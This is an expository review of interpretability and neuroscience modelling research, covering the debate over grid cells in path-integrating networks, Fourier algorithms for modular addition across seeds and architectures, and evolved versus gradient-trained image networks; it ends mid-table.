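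Grid cells are well suited to tracking position. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that when an animal steps 10 cm north, the next cell to fire in a module is the one whose lattice is shifted 10 cm north of the current cell's, wherever the animal is. Place cells with one field each could follow the same rule, but the brain would need a separate cell for every position.

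In *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, Burak and Fiete (2009) showed that a network with hand-designed connections can produce triangular grids from velocity and heading alone. But designers choose such connections to produce grids, so such a model can't show that the task of tracking position leads to them. Training a network on the task offered a way to test whether it does.

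### The claim that path integration produces grid cells

The usual model is a recurrent network, which updates a vector of unit activities $g_t$ at every time step:

$$g_{t+1}=\phi(Wg_t+Bv_t+b)$$

Here $v_t$ is the simulated animal's velocity, $W$, $B$ and $b$ are learned, and $\phi$ is a non-linear function. An output layer estimates the animal's position from $g_t$. After training, researchers average each unit's activity at every location to get its rate map, then look for lattices in these maps.

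Cueva and Wei (2018) reported grid-like units in networks trained to output their coordinates. In the same year, Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues gave a mathematical account of the patterns in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). Using the reasoning that Kanwisher and colleagues describe, many readers inferred that the brain has grid cells because tracking position requires them.

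Nayebi and colleagues (2021) seemed to strengthen the case by reporting that path-integrating networks predicted recorded activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as activity from other mice did. However, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete later found that networks whose activity varied in more dimensions scored higher on this comparison. A regression can use the extra dimensions to fit the recordings more closely, whether or not the network works like the brain. They warn that this correlation is not yet strong evidence.

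Sorscher and colleagues found faults in the two earlier models. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square. The most grid-like units of Banino and colleagues scored no higher than smoothed random noise, and their network usually froze when the simulated animal walked beyond the training arena. Sorscher and colleagues then varied the target output in three architectures. Each output unit stood for a place cell and had to respond most strongly at its own location. All three architectures learned square lattices when the response was a broad bump, and irregular patterns when an inhibitory surround encircled the bump. They learned hexagonal lattices when the experimenters also prevented negative activity or connections.

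One of the three was a feedforward network that received place-cell activity instead of velocity and did not path-integrate. Sorscher and colleagues therefore found hexagonal patterns even without the task that was supposed to explain them.

### The sweep of 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how likely a network trained to path-integrate is to develop grid cells. They varied the architecture (four kinds of recurrent network), activation function (sigmoid, tanh, linear or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), optimizer, dropout, initialization, weight penalty, random seed and training target. For targets made of bumps, they also varied the width of the bumps, the size and strength of the surround, and the number of places where each output unit responds.

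A network counted as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres square. The grid score, used to detect grid cells, is high when a unit's map matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees, as a triangular lattice does. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8. This rule is lenient, and the score can also be high for a map with triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern.

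Most networks learned the task and few had such a unit, though the text gives no overall percentages for either. The type of target made the largest difference:

| Target | What the network must output | Lattices |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | two coordinates | no |
| Polar | distance and angle | no |
| Gaussian | a bump of activity around each output unit's location | no better than filtered noise |
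| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | a bump minus a wider bump of the same height | no |
| Difference of Gaussians, other heights | the same, with adjustable heights | very rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | the same, with each bump first scaled to sum to one | in some networks, depending on width and seed |
| Difference of softmaxes, mixed | the same, with varied widths and several bumps per unit | no |

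The networks with the mixed target tracked position as accurately as those with the regular one, so poor training can't explain why their grid cells disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that several earlier papers describe the target as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but the code for those papers computes a difference of softmaxes. Researchers who followed the written description would not have obtained the grids.

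The networks that did form lattices usually had a single module, and its spacing increased with the target's width. The experimenter sets this spacing by choosing the width, so the early models don't predict the spacing of the brain's grids.

### Why some targets produce a lattice

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues simplifies the problem by treating each hidden unit's activity as a fixed map over positions and asking which maps best allow a linear output layer to reproduce the target. Let $g$ be one unit's map, and let $\Sigma$ record how similar the target outputs are at each pair of positions. During learning, the map changes according to

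$$\frac{dg}{dt}=\Sigma g-\lambda g$$

where $\lambda$ comes from a constraint on the size of $g$. If the similarity between two positions depends only on the displacement between them, any wave pattern keeps its shape as it grows. The growth rate of a wave with frequency $k$ is $|\tilde p(k)|^2-\lambda$, where $\tilde p$ is the Fourier transform of one target bump, which gives the strength of each frequency in it. The fastest-growing frequency eventually dominates the map.

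For a Gaussian bump, $\tilde p$ is largest at $k=0$, which corresponds to uniform activity and no pattern. For a difference of Gaussians in two dimensions,

$$\tilde p(k)\propto \alpha_E\sigma_E^2\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-\alpha_I\sigma_I^2\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

where $\alpha_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the height and width of the central bump, and $\alpha_I$ and $\sigma_I$ those of the surround. Suppose the surround is twice as wide as the centre. If the heights are equal, the strength $|\tilde p|^2$ at $k=0$ is about 100 times that of the best wave, so no lattice should form. If the centre is four times as high, the two parts cancel at $k=0$, and growth is fastest at $k=0.96/\sigma_E$. With a width of 12 cm, this is a wavelength of 78 cm. A difference of softmaxes comes close to this balance automatically, because both of its parts sum to one.

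The target selects a wavelength but not a direction, so waves in all directions grow equally fast. Preventing negative activity adds a term that favours sets of three waves whose frequency vectors sum to zero. Three vectors of equal length sum to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart, and three such waves add up to a hexagonal lattice. A square lattice consists of two perpendicular waves, so this term does not favour it.

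Sorscher and colleagues used this theory to reply to the sweep in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), arguing that hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". The theory requires a target that favours a nonzero frequency, and coordinates and broad bumps don't. By this argument, the theory correctly predicts that networks trained on those targets won't form hexagons, so it is a mistake to count them as failures.

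This is a strong argument. Sorscher and colleagues published the theory in 2019, before the sweep, so they didn't invent its conditions to explain away the results. A theory of when a structure forms is also more informative than a count of how often it forms, because the count mixes settings where grids should form under the theory with settings where they shouldn't.

### The counter-reply

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the theory concerns the frequencies in the target and has nothing to do with path integration. They therefore saw the reply as confirming their main point. Sorscher and colleagues had even obtained grid-like units in autoencoders, which only reproduce their input and receive no velocity signal.

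They also disputed that the theory's conditions are enough to produce lattices. In the original sweep, they had trained 1,086 networks with differences of Gaussians, sampling densely where the theory allows lattices. One scored higher than the networks with a difference of softmaxes, but two others that differed from it only in their random seeds did not. The theory ignores how a recurrent network learns, so it is unsurprising that the theory describes real training only roughly.

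The two teams also disagreed about Gaussian targets. Sorscher and colleagues released code that produced square lattices with these targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more complex architecture with a dropout rate of 50 percent, and that lowering the dropout rate or replacing the optimizer removed the lattices without making the network less accurate at tracking position. They then returned to the simpler architecture and tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm, but none gave lattices that scored better than filtered noise.

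They found a similar problem with the explanation of hexagons. With a difference of softmaxes, switching from tanh to ReLU raised the scores for hexagonal lattices, as the theory predicts, but it raised the scores for square lattices even more. Both kinds of lattice appeared in the same networks. The comparison used only three seeds for each activation function, but training lasted 20 times as long as in the 2023 paper, so the square lattices are unlikely to be due to incomplete training.

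### What remains of each side's case

Sorscher and colleagues are still right that grids don't appear at random across the sweep. A target that favours a suitable frequency makes lattices far more likely, and coordinate and Gaussian targets fail to produce them in simple recurrent networks, which fits the theory. But the word "precisely" overstates the match, since most networks inside the predicted region had no lattices and many ReLU networks formed square ones.

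Schaeffer and colleagues are still right that path integration does not require grid cells and is not enough to produce them. They trained thousands of networks that track position accurately without a lattice. But their standard for accuracy, an error below 10 cm, doesn't show that a network can keep tracking its position outside the training arena. Sorscher and colleagues found that networks with equally low errors inside the arena could differ greatly outside it. Grid cells might still help with larger spaces, and testing this would require comparing networks that generalize equally well.

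Researchers also disagree about whether the target's shape belongs to the task or the recipe. If the task is to know one's position, two coordinates work as well as a set of bumps, so the target's shape is part of the recipe. But in the brain, grid cells send signals to place cells. If the task is to drive those cells, the shape of their responses is part of the task, and biologists have to measure it. The measurements so far don't favour the shape that yields grids. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) point out in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that place cells cluster at borders, landmarks and rewarded locations, and that even a single cell can have fields of different widths. Both facts conflict with the assumption that the similarity between place cell responses at two positions depends only on the displacement between them. Place cells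 also lack the inhibitory surround.

### Which part path integration explains

In their review of the field, Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the need for particular settings a fatal problem, because the brain could use those settings. They see the difference-of-Gaussians target as a more serious problem, since there is no evidence that place cells respond this way. They still conclude that grid cells serve path integration, and give a reason that the argument about hexagons had obscured.

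Networks trained only to encode position can form hexagonal lattices, but these lattices fall into two groups whose orientations differ by about 30 degrees. In the brain, all lattices in a module share one orientation. Adding path integration to the same kind of encoding task aligns the networks' lattices. In these models, the target or another coding demand therefore produces the hexagons, and path integration gives them a shared orientation. The alignment result is better evidence about function than the presence of hexagons, because the comparison changes the task itself and because alignment makes a module useful for updating position.

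Dorrell and Whittington report that in standard recurrent networks with grid cells, other units with activity in parallel bands seem to perform path integration, and the networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. The grids apparently form from the bands because grids lower the loss. A network can therefore form a structure while training on a task without using it for that task, and only ablation can reveal this.

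Newer models mostly replace the place-cell target with a requirement that neural activity preserve distances, so that doubling the length of a small step doubles the change in activity. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) cites a model of this kind in which all units were grid-like, and *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) reports that hexagonal patterns emerged robustly when such a requirement was combined with path integration. Replacing the target avoids the implausible place cells, but it may not avoid the original objection. Dorrell and Whittington show that one version of the requirement also favours a single frequency, set by a length the experimenter chooses.

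Models need to meet still more demands to produce several modules of grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that do so without having the modules built in. Both use a loss that stops rewarding a network for separating two positions once their activity patterns are far enough apart. One comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who trained networks without any position target. The two sides are now closer, since both obtain grid cells from path integration combined with other demands, but it is still unclear which of these demands are necessary.

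### Inferring a function and finding constraints

An *eLife* reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's article distinguishes two uses of such models. If biologists know the constraints on a circuit, a modeller can train networks under those constraints to perform a proposed function, and grid cells in the trained networks support the proposal. If biologists know the function, a modeller can instead search for constraints that produce grid cells, to learn about the circuit. The reviewer recounts the criticism that Sorscher and colleagues and others tried to do both at once. Someone who adjusts the constraints until grid cells appear can't then use them as evidence for the function, because other constraints might have led to a different solution.

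Dorrell and Whittington reject this division. They regard a theory as the whole procedure that generates predictions, including its parameters, so one that works only in a narrow range is correct only in that range. They recommend keeping models that remain useful and running parameter sweeps to show where each claim holds.

Their position is reasonable if the aim is to predict recordings. A second reviewer mentions a 2025 study by Redman and colleagues in which the model of Sorscher and colleagues loosely reproduced small differences in grid orientation and spacing within a module. Nobody had chosen the target to produce those differences, so this is a fair test of the model. But the first reviewer's distinction matters when the question is whether a task requires a structure. In counterfactual retraining, the experimenter has to choose the variants without regard to whether they produce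 the structure, or the result will partly reflect that choice.

### How the choice of runs determines the percentage

Researcher discretion can bias a sweep in either direction. Suppose grid cells form in 60 percent of networks with one target and in none with any other. If a fifth of the runs use that target, 12 percent of all networks will have grid cells. If four fifths use it, 48 percent will. In general, the overall share is

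$$P=\sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of networks with the structure under condition $c$, and $w_c$ is the share of runs that the experimenter gave to that condition. Training reveals $p_c$, but the experimenter decides $w_c$.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't have the resources to test every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids in earlier papers. This makes the low overall frequency they found more persuasive than if they had spread runs over unlikely settings. But that frequency isn't the probability that a path-integrating network has grid cells, because there is no natural way to weight each architecture, optimizer or target. For example, the dense search with differences of Gaussians added over a thousand runs but almost no lattices. Running it twice would have lowered the overall percentage without providing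 new information about the other targets.

The argument over the target's width shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Sorscher and colleagues called the difference of softmaxes robust after testing widths from 11 to 13 cm, while Schaeffer and colleagues called it sensitive after testing widths from 8 to 20 cm. Network size didn't explain the disagreement, because the grids were still sensitive to width when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their sweep with 4,096 units, as in the reply, instead of 1,024. Each description can be true of the range tested. Deciding which range matters requires a reason from outside the experiment, such as the widths of real place fields.

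Some conclusions from a sweep don't depend on these choices. A comparison between two targets with everything else held fixed is valid however many other runs the experimenter makes. A single accurate network without grid cells is still evidence against their necessity, too. But a claim that grid cells arise "generically" depends on how often they arise, so it is meaningful only if its author specifies the range of recipes.

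The number of grid cells a study reports depends on its grid-score threshold as well as on the networks it trains. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks of 2,048 units to predict the next sensory input from incomplete earlier inputs and the animal's own movement, with no position target. In their main network, 58 units had a grid score above 0.3, and 542 had periodic fields when they lowered the threshold to 0.1. They used the lower threshold in a sweep of 1,000 configurations and report that grid and place cells coexist across the sweep, although grid-like patterns failed to form when the input was heavily masked. These counts cannot be compared with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who required a score of 0.8 but from only one unit.

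The number of grid-like units also varies with the random seed. Across ten seeds, Wang and colleagues found an average of 30 at the 0.3 threshold, with a standard deviation of 19. Their main network had nearly twice the average. When they removed Dale's law, the rule that each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them, the number of grid-like units among those without direct input fell from 58 to 3. This suggests that the rule matters, although both counts lie only about one and a half standard deviations from the average across seeds. Training networks from several seeds with the rule and several without it would show how much of the fall comes from the rule and how much from the choice of main network.

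## Modular addition across seeds and architectures

Most of the networks in Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep learned to track position, but few formed lattices. By contrast, networks that learn modular addition represent numbers with waves under most training recipes, whatever the seed. Researchers still disagree about whether these networks have all learned the same thing, because some researchers compare the waves, some the frequencies, and others the calculations that use the waves.

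### Addition on a circle

Modular addition takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives the remainder after dividing their sum by a fixed number $p$, usually a prime. With $p=5$, 2 + 4 gives 1. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary labels, with no indication that 3 comes after 2, and must choose the correct answer from $p$ possibilities.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo $p=113$, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized the training pairs but did badly on the others until about epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds.

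The embedding places each number $a$ at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle. Here $w=2\pi k/p$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two points using

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct remainder.

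With $p=5$ and $k=1$, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart. For 2 + 4, the first formula gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (0.588)(−0.951) = 0.309, which is the cosine of 72 degrees, the angle of the number 1. Candidate 1 therefore scores 1, candidates 0 and 2 score 0.309, and candidates 3 and 4 score −0.809.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At $k=35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The trained network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in its scores. Removing all other frequencies from the output improved its test loss.

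### Which parts recur across seeds

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the first only in their seeds. All five used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies.

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

There are 56 distinct frequencies, since $k$ and $p-k$ give the same cosine. No frequency occurs in more than two networks. Comparing the networks in pairs gives three matches, close to the average of 2.8 for random sets of these sizes, so the choice of frequencies looks random.

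Multiplying every number by the same nonzero $k$ preserves addition, because $ka+kb=k(a+b)$, and turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency $k$. If the modulus $p$ is prime and the numbers arrive as arbitrary labels, all nonzero frequencies are therefore equivalent for the task, so the seed determines which ones the network learns. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) removes this symmetry by encoding the inputs so that some frequencies are stronger than others. Small networks then learn the frequencies in order from strongest to weakest.

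Repeating a run with new seeds changes very little about how a network is trained, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the depth, the prime, the share of pairs used for training and the regularization. Every network that had weight decay and generalized used a version of the Fourier algorithm. Networks without regularization memorized the training pairs and never generalized. Networks with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights also never generalized. These failures provide little evidence about whether the task requires the algorithm, since the networks did not learn the task.

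In networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay, the embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a few dominate, was between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the other networks. Yet two of the dropout networks had a test loss below 10⁻⁸, and a sum of cosines explained 86 and 89 percent of the variance in their output scores. Whether an experimenter recorded the structure as lost or preserved would therefore have depended on whether they measured the embeddings or the outputs.

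Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, changed the loss more drastically by giving each unit of a feed-forward network a position in space and penalizing every connection according to its strength and length. With $p=59$ and 80 percent of the pairs used for training, the network still reached 100 percent accuracy and split into three groups of units. The embeddings for two groups formed circles, and those for the third formed a three-dimensional bow tie. Removing any one group lowered accuracy to between 15 and 34 percent, so the groups worked together much as the frequencies do in the transformer.

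The seed also affects how quickly a network learns. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated Nanda and colleagues' experiment with 40 seeds, and some networks converged thousands of epochs before others. Hu and colleagues attribute this variation to the architecture and training settings rather than to the task, because small stabilizing changes, such as adding normalization layers, made training less sensitive to the seed.

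### The clock and the pizza

The formula for $\cos w(a+b)$ requires multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested what happens without it. They trained transformers with $p=59$ and replaced the matrix $M$ of attention weights with

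$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha=1$ attention is ordinary. At $\alpha=0$ every token has the same weight whatever the input.

The networks used two main algorithms, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock and the pizza. For a single frequency, these give candidate $c$ the scores

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c)$$
$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

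The clock is Nanda and colleagues' algorithm. The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle $w(a+b)/2$, half the angle the network needs. The feed-forward layer can double this angle using absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily.

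The pizza algorithm's weakness is the extra factor in its formula, the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example with $p=5$, this factor is 0.309 for 2 and 4, which reduces the correct answer's lead over its nearest competitor from 0.69 to 0.21. If two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre and all information about their sum is lost. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10.

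When $p$ is prime, no two inputs are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some pairs come close. With $p=59$ and $k=1$, a difference of 29 gives a factor of 0.027. At $k=2$ the same difference gives 0.999, so a network can compensate for the small factor at one frequency by using several. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three circles, the pizza network's accuracy was 91.4 percent, while a clock network's stayed at 100 percent.

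Most networks with circular embeddings used the pizza algorithm at low values of $\alpha$ and the clock algorithm at high values. The switch came at a higher value in wider networks. The boundary isn't strict, since Zhong and colleagues found a pizza in a very wide network with ordinary attention after several tries. All these networks had perfect validation accuracy. Changing how much attention depends on the input therefore kept the circular embeddings but changed the calculation that used them.

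Circular embeddings were less common than one would expect from Nanda and colleagues' results. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31 percent had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' standard. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. Some of the other networks had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves.

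The standard for circularity may exclude some networks that do use circles. It requires the four directions in which the embeddings vary most to be almost pure waves, with an average score of at least 99.5 percent. If a network has two circles of equal size, these directions are not unique, and each can be an equal mixture of two frequencies. The score would then be 50 percent even though both circles were perfect. Searching the whole embedding for frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues did, would avoid this problem and show how many of the rejected networks lack circles.

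The output formula doesn't fully identify the mechanism either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) constructs a ReLU network without attention that, for any choice of nonzero frequencies, adds correctly with a probability approaching 1 as the network gets wider. Each unit shifts its wave for $a$ and its wave for $b$ by independent random amounts. Averaged over these shifts, the score depends only on $a+b-c$, just as in the clock. Zhong and colleagues observed a similar effect in training. When a feed-forward network received the two embeddings side by side, its scores depended little on $a-b$, unlike those of a network that received their sum.

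### Permutations and other groups

Modular addition forms a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Rotations and rearrangements also form groups. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained feed-forward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, to test whether the Fourier solution generalizes to other groups.

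They propose that the networks represent each element as a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. The embeddings supply the matrices for $a$ and $b$, and the feed-forward layer multiplies them. The output layer multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate $c$ and adds up the diagonal entries of the product. This sum is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the sum is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

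A group usually has several such sets of matrices, called representations, which play the role of frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the 120 permutations of five objects, changing only the seed. The networks most often learned two representations, typically one that records whether a permutation is even or odd and one that uses four-by-four matrices. But both the number and the selection of representations varied. The researchers call this "weak universality", meaning that the general algorithm recurs while its particular features vary.

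In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on permutations of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They found that the input to almost every unit takes only a few values. Each value corresponds to a coset, a class of permutations such as all those that move object 5 to position 2.

One of their units tests whether two permutations, applied in turn, move 5 to 1. If the first permutation moves 5 to 2, it contributes −2. If the second moves 2 to 1, it contributes +2, and the total is 0. If the second moves 4 to 1 instead, it contributes −2 and the total is −4. The total is 0 only when the first permutation moves 5 to the position that the second moves to 1. A second unit with the signs reversed recovers the negative totals that ReLU removes. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and position,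 identify the combined permutation.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) describes this result as refuting Chughtai and colleagues' universality claim, but the two accounts partly overlap. Apart from a constant, any function that depends only on where a permutation moves one object can be written using the four-by-four matrices, so finding that representation in the weights fits both accounts. They differ over whether the feed-forward layer multiplies matrices or checks for matches, and only tests of that step can decide between them.

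### A shared algorithm or a trivial description

McCracken and colleagues argue that the different solutions to modular addition are all versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. For example, only 8 has the remainders 2 and 3. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors like this, but waves can sort numbers into approximate classes.

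In Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, the numbers 0, 8 and 16 are almost indistinguishable at frequency 14. Frequency 35 separates 8 from 0 but leaves 16 close to 0, with a cosine of 0.961. Frequency 52 separates 16 from 0, with a cosine of −0.65. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate class, and together they leave one number. On this account, the clock and the pizza compute the classes differently but combine them in the same way.

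The theory also predicts that in networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, five networks with $p=53$ used 3.2 frequencies on average, and five with $p=109$ used 4.2. This fits the prediction, but the range of $p$ is narrow, and the networks with the smaller prime had five times the weight decay.

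Persistence is trivial if every network that gets the right answers must fit the description. "The scores are a sum of cosines" is trivial in this sense. Consider a lookup table that gives the correct answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. Its score for $c$ is

$$\frac1p\left(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

so the lookup table is a sum of cosines too, with all frequencies equally strong. For $p=113$, any five frequencies would explain only 9 percent of the variance in its scores. The five in Nanda and colleagues' network explained 95 percent, so the finding that says something about the network is how few frequencies it uses.

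This test doesn't help with a network that uses every frequency, so the evidence has to come from inside the network, such as whether each unit specializes in one frequency. For 433 of the 512 feed-forward units in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the unit's variance.

McCracken and colleagues' description is not trivial by this standard, because a network that memorized every pair without sorting numbers into approximate classes would be perfectly accurate but wouldn't fit it. The description also predicts how many frequencies a network needs, which further experiments could contradict. But many different calculations fit the description, so finding that it holds across networks supports only a broad claim about the task. Zhong and colleagues' networks without circular embeddings would be a hard test for it, because they solve the task but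 least resemble the familiar solutions.

### Margin maximization

One theoretical explanation for the recurring waves is that they may be the most efficient way to separate right answers from wrong ones. A network's margin is the correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer, across all pairs of inputs. Multiplying the weights by a constant can increase the margin without improving the network, so mathematicians compare margins at a fixed total size of the weights.

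Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, proved that the networks with the largest possible margin for modular addition are Fourier networks. Every unit responds to a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses all $(p-1)/2$ of them. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of $k$ numbers, for networks with at least

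$$2^{2k-1}\cdot\frac{p-1}{2}$$

hidden units. For two numbers and $p=113$, this is 448 units. A trained network that added four numbers modulo 47, with the 2,944 units that the formula requires, did learn all 23 frequencies.

The proof by Morwani and colleagues makes several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer, no attention, and units that square their input.
- The training data include every pair.
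- The measure of weight size is an unusual one, which adds up the cubed length of each unit's weights. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squares.
- Training reaches the best possible solution under a vanishingly small penalty on that measure.

The assumption about squaring may matter least. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the learned features depend on the even part of the activation function, the part that is the same for $u$ and $-u$. ReLU equals $u/2 + |u|/2$, so its even part is $|u|/2$, and $u^2$ is also even.

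The last assumption is more serious, because a theorem about the best solution doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* presents its analysis as an explanation of which solutions gradient descent tends to find, but *Alternating Gradient Flows* says that a precise theory of why these features emerge is still an open problem.

If a shallow network uses all the frequencies, as in the theorem, every seed produces the same set. In Nanda and colleagues' transformers, which had trainable embeddings, attention and partial data, each seed produced a different small set. Whether the same frequencies recur across seeds therefore depends on the architecture, even though the task is the same.

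### Recurrence in language models

Periodic features also form when modular addition is only part of a task. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a transformer on problems that combine assigning values to variables with adding them, and one of the transformer's units closely matched the theoretical pattern for frequency 11. But this is still a small network trained on artificial data.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether similar neurons recur across networks trained on ordinary text. They compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds by correlating the activity of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. Most of these recurring neurons had a clear interpretation and belonged to a few families.

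The low share doesn't mean the models learned mostly different things, because a feature can be spread over several neurons, as class selectivity can. As with the frequencies in modular addition, the parts can differ between models while something more general recurs. For modular addition, there is a mathematical theory of what that might be, but there is no such theory for ordinary text.

Number features are an exception, because arithmetic supplies a theory. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied EleutherAI's GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All three language models represented numbers on a helix that combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the paper proposes that they add with a version of the clock algorithm. The periods probably recur because of decimal notation, in which the last digit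 repeats every 10 numbers. Decimal text therefore favors some frequencies in a way that arbitrary labels do not.

Released models differ in many ways at once, which makes comparisons between them poorly controlled. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, ran a more controlled test. Pretrained models used low-frequency features to estimate the size of a sum and high-frequency features to compute its remainders, such as whether it is even. Models trained from scratch on addition alone used only low-frequency features and were less accurate. Giving an untrained model pretrained token embeddings before it learned addition restored the accuracy. Training on addition alone was evidently not enough to produce the high-frequency features in these models. But because the models without those features were less accurate, the experiment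 doesn't show that accurate addition is possible without them.

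## The same image from an evolved network and a gradient-trained one

Gradient descent trained every network in the earlier cases, so those experiments can't show whether gradient descent favours some structures over others. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that people had bred on a website with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same images. The images were nearly identical, but the networks looked very different inside.

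### Breeding images on Picbreeder

The website, Picbreeder, showed a user 15 images at a time. The user picked the most appealing ones, and the site mutated and combined the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Users could publish an image for others to develop further, and the site had no overall goal.

Each network draws one image. The network takes a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Its units apply functions, such as sines and Gaussians, that make regular patterns easy to draw. For example, a unit that computes $2e^{-x^2}-1$ outputs 0.56 at both $x=0.5$ and $x=-0.5$. If later units receive $x$ only through this unit, their outputs on the left of the image mirror those on the right.

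The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, changed the weights and sometimes added units and connections. The first networks had one hidden unit and five connections. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces one well-known image, a skull, through 74 generations. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and its final network had 57 connections.

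### What the comparison matched

Kumar and colleagues first gave the skull's evolved wiring new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull, but all three runs got stuck. They then converted the evolved network into a layered one that computes exactly the same function, adding units that copy a value forward wherever a connection had skipped layers. Finally, they took a network with the same layers, allowed every connection between neighbouring layers, and trained it from random weights. It learned the image easily.

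| | Evolved skull | Trained skull |
|---|---|---|
| Image | original | nearly identical |
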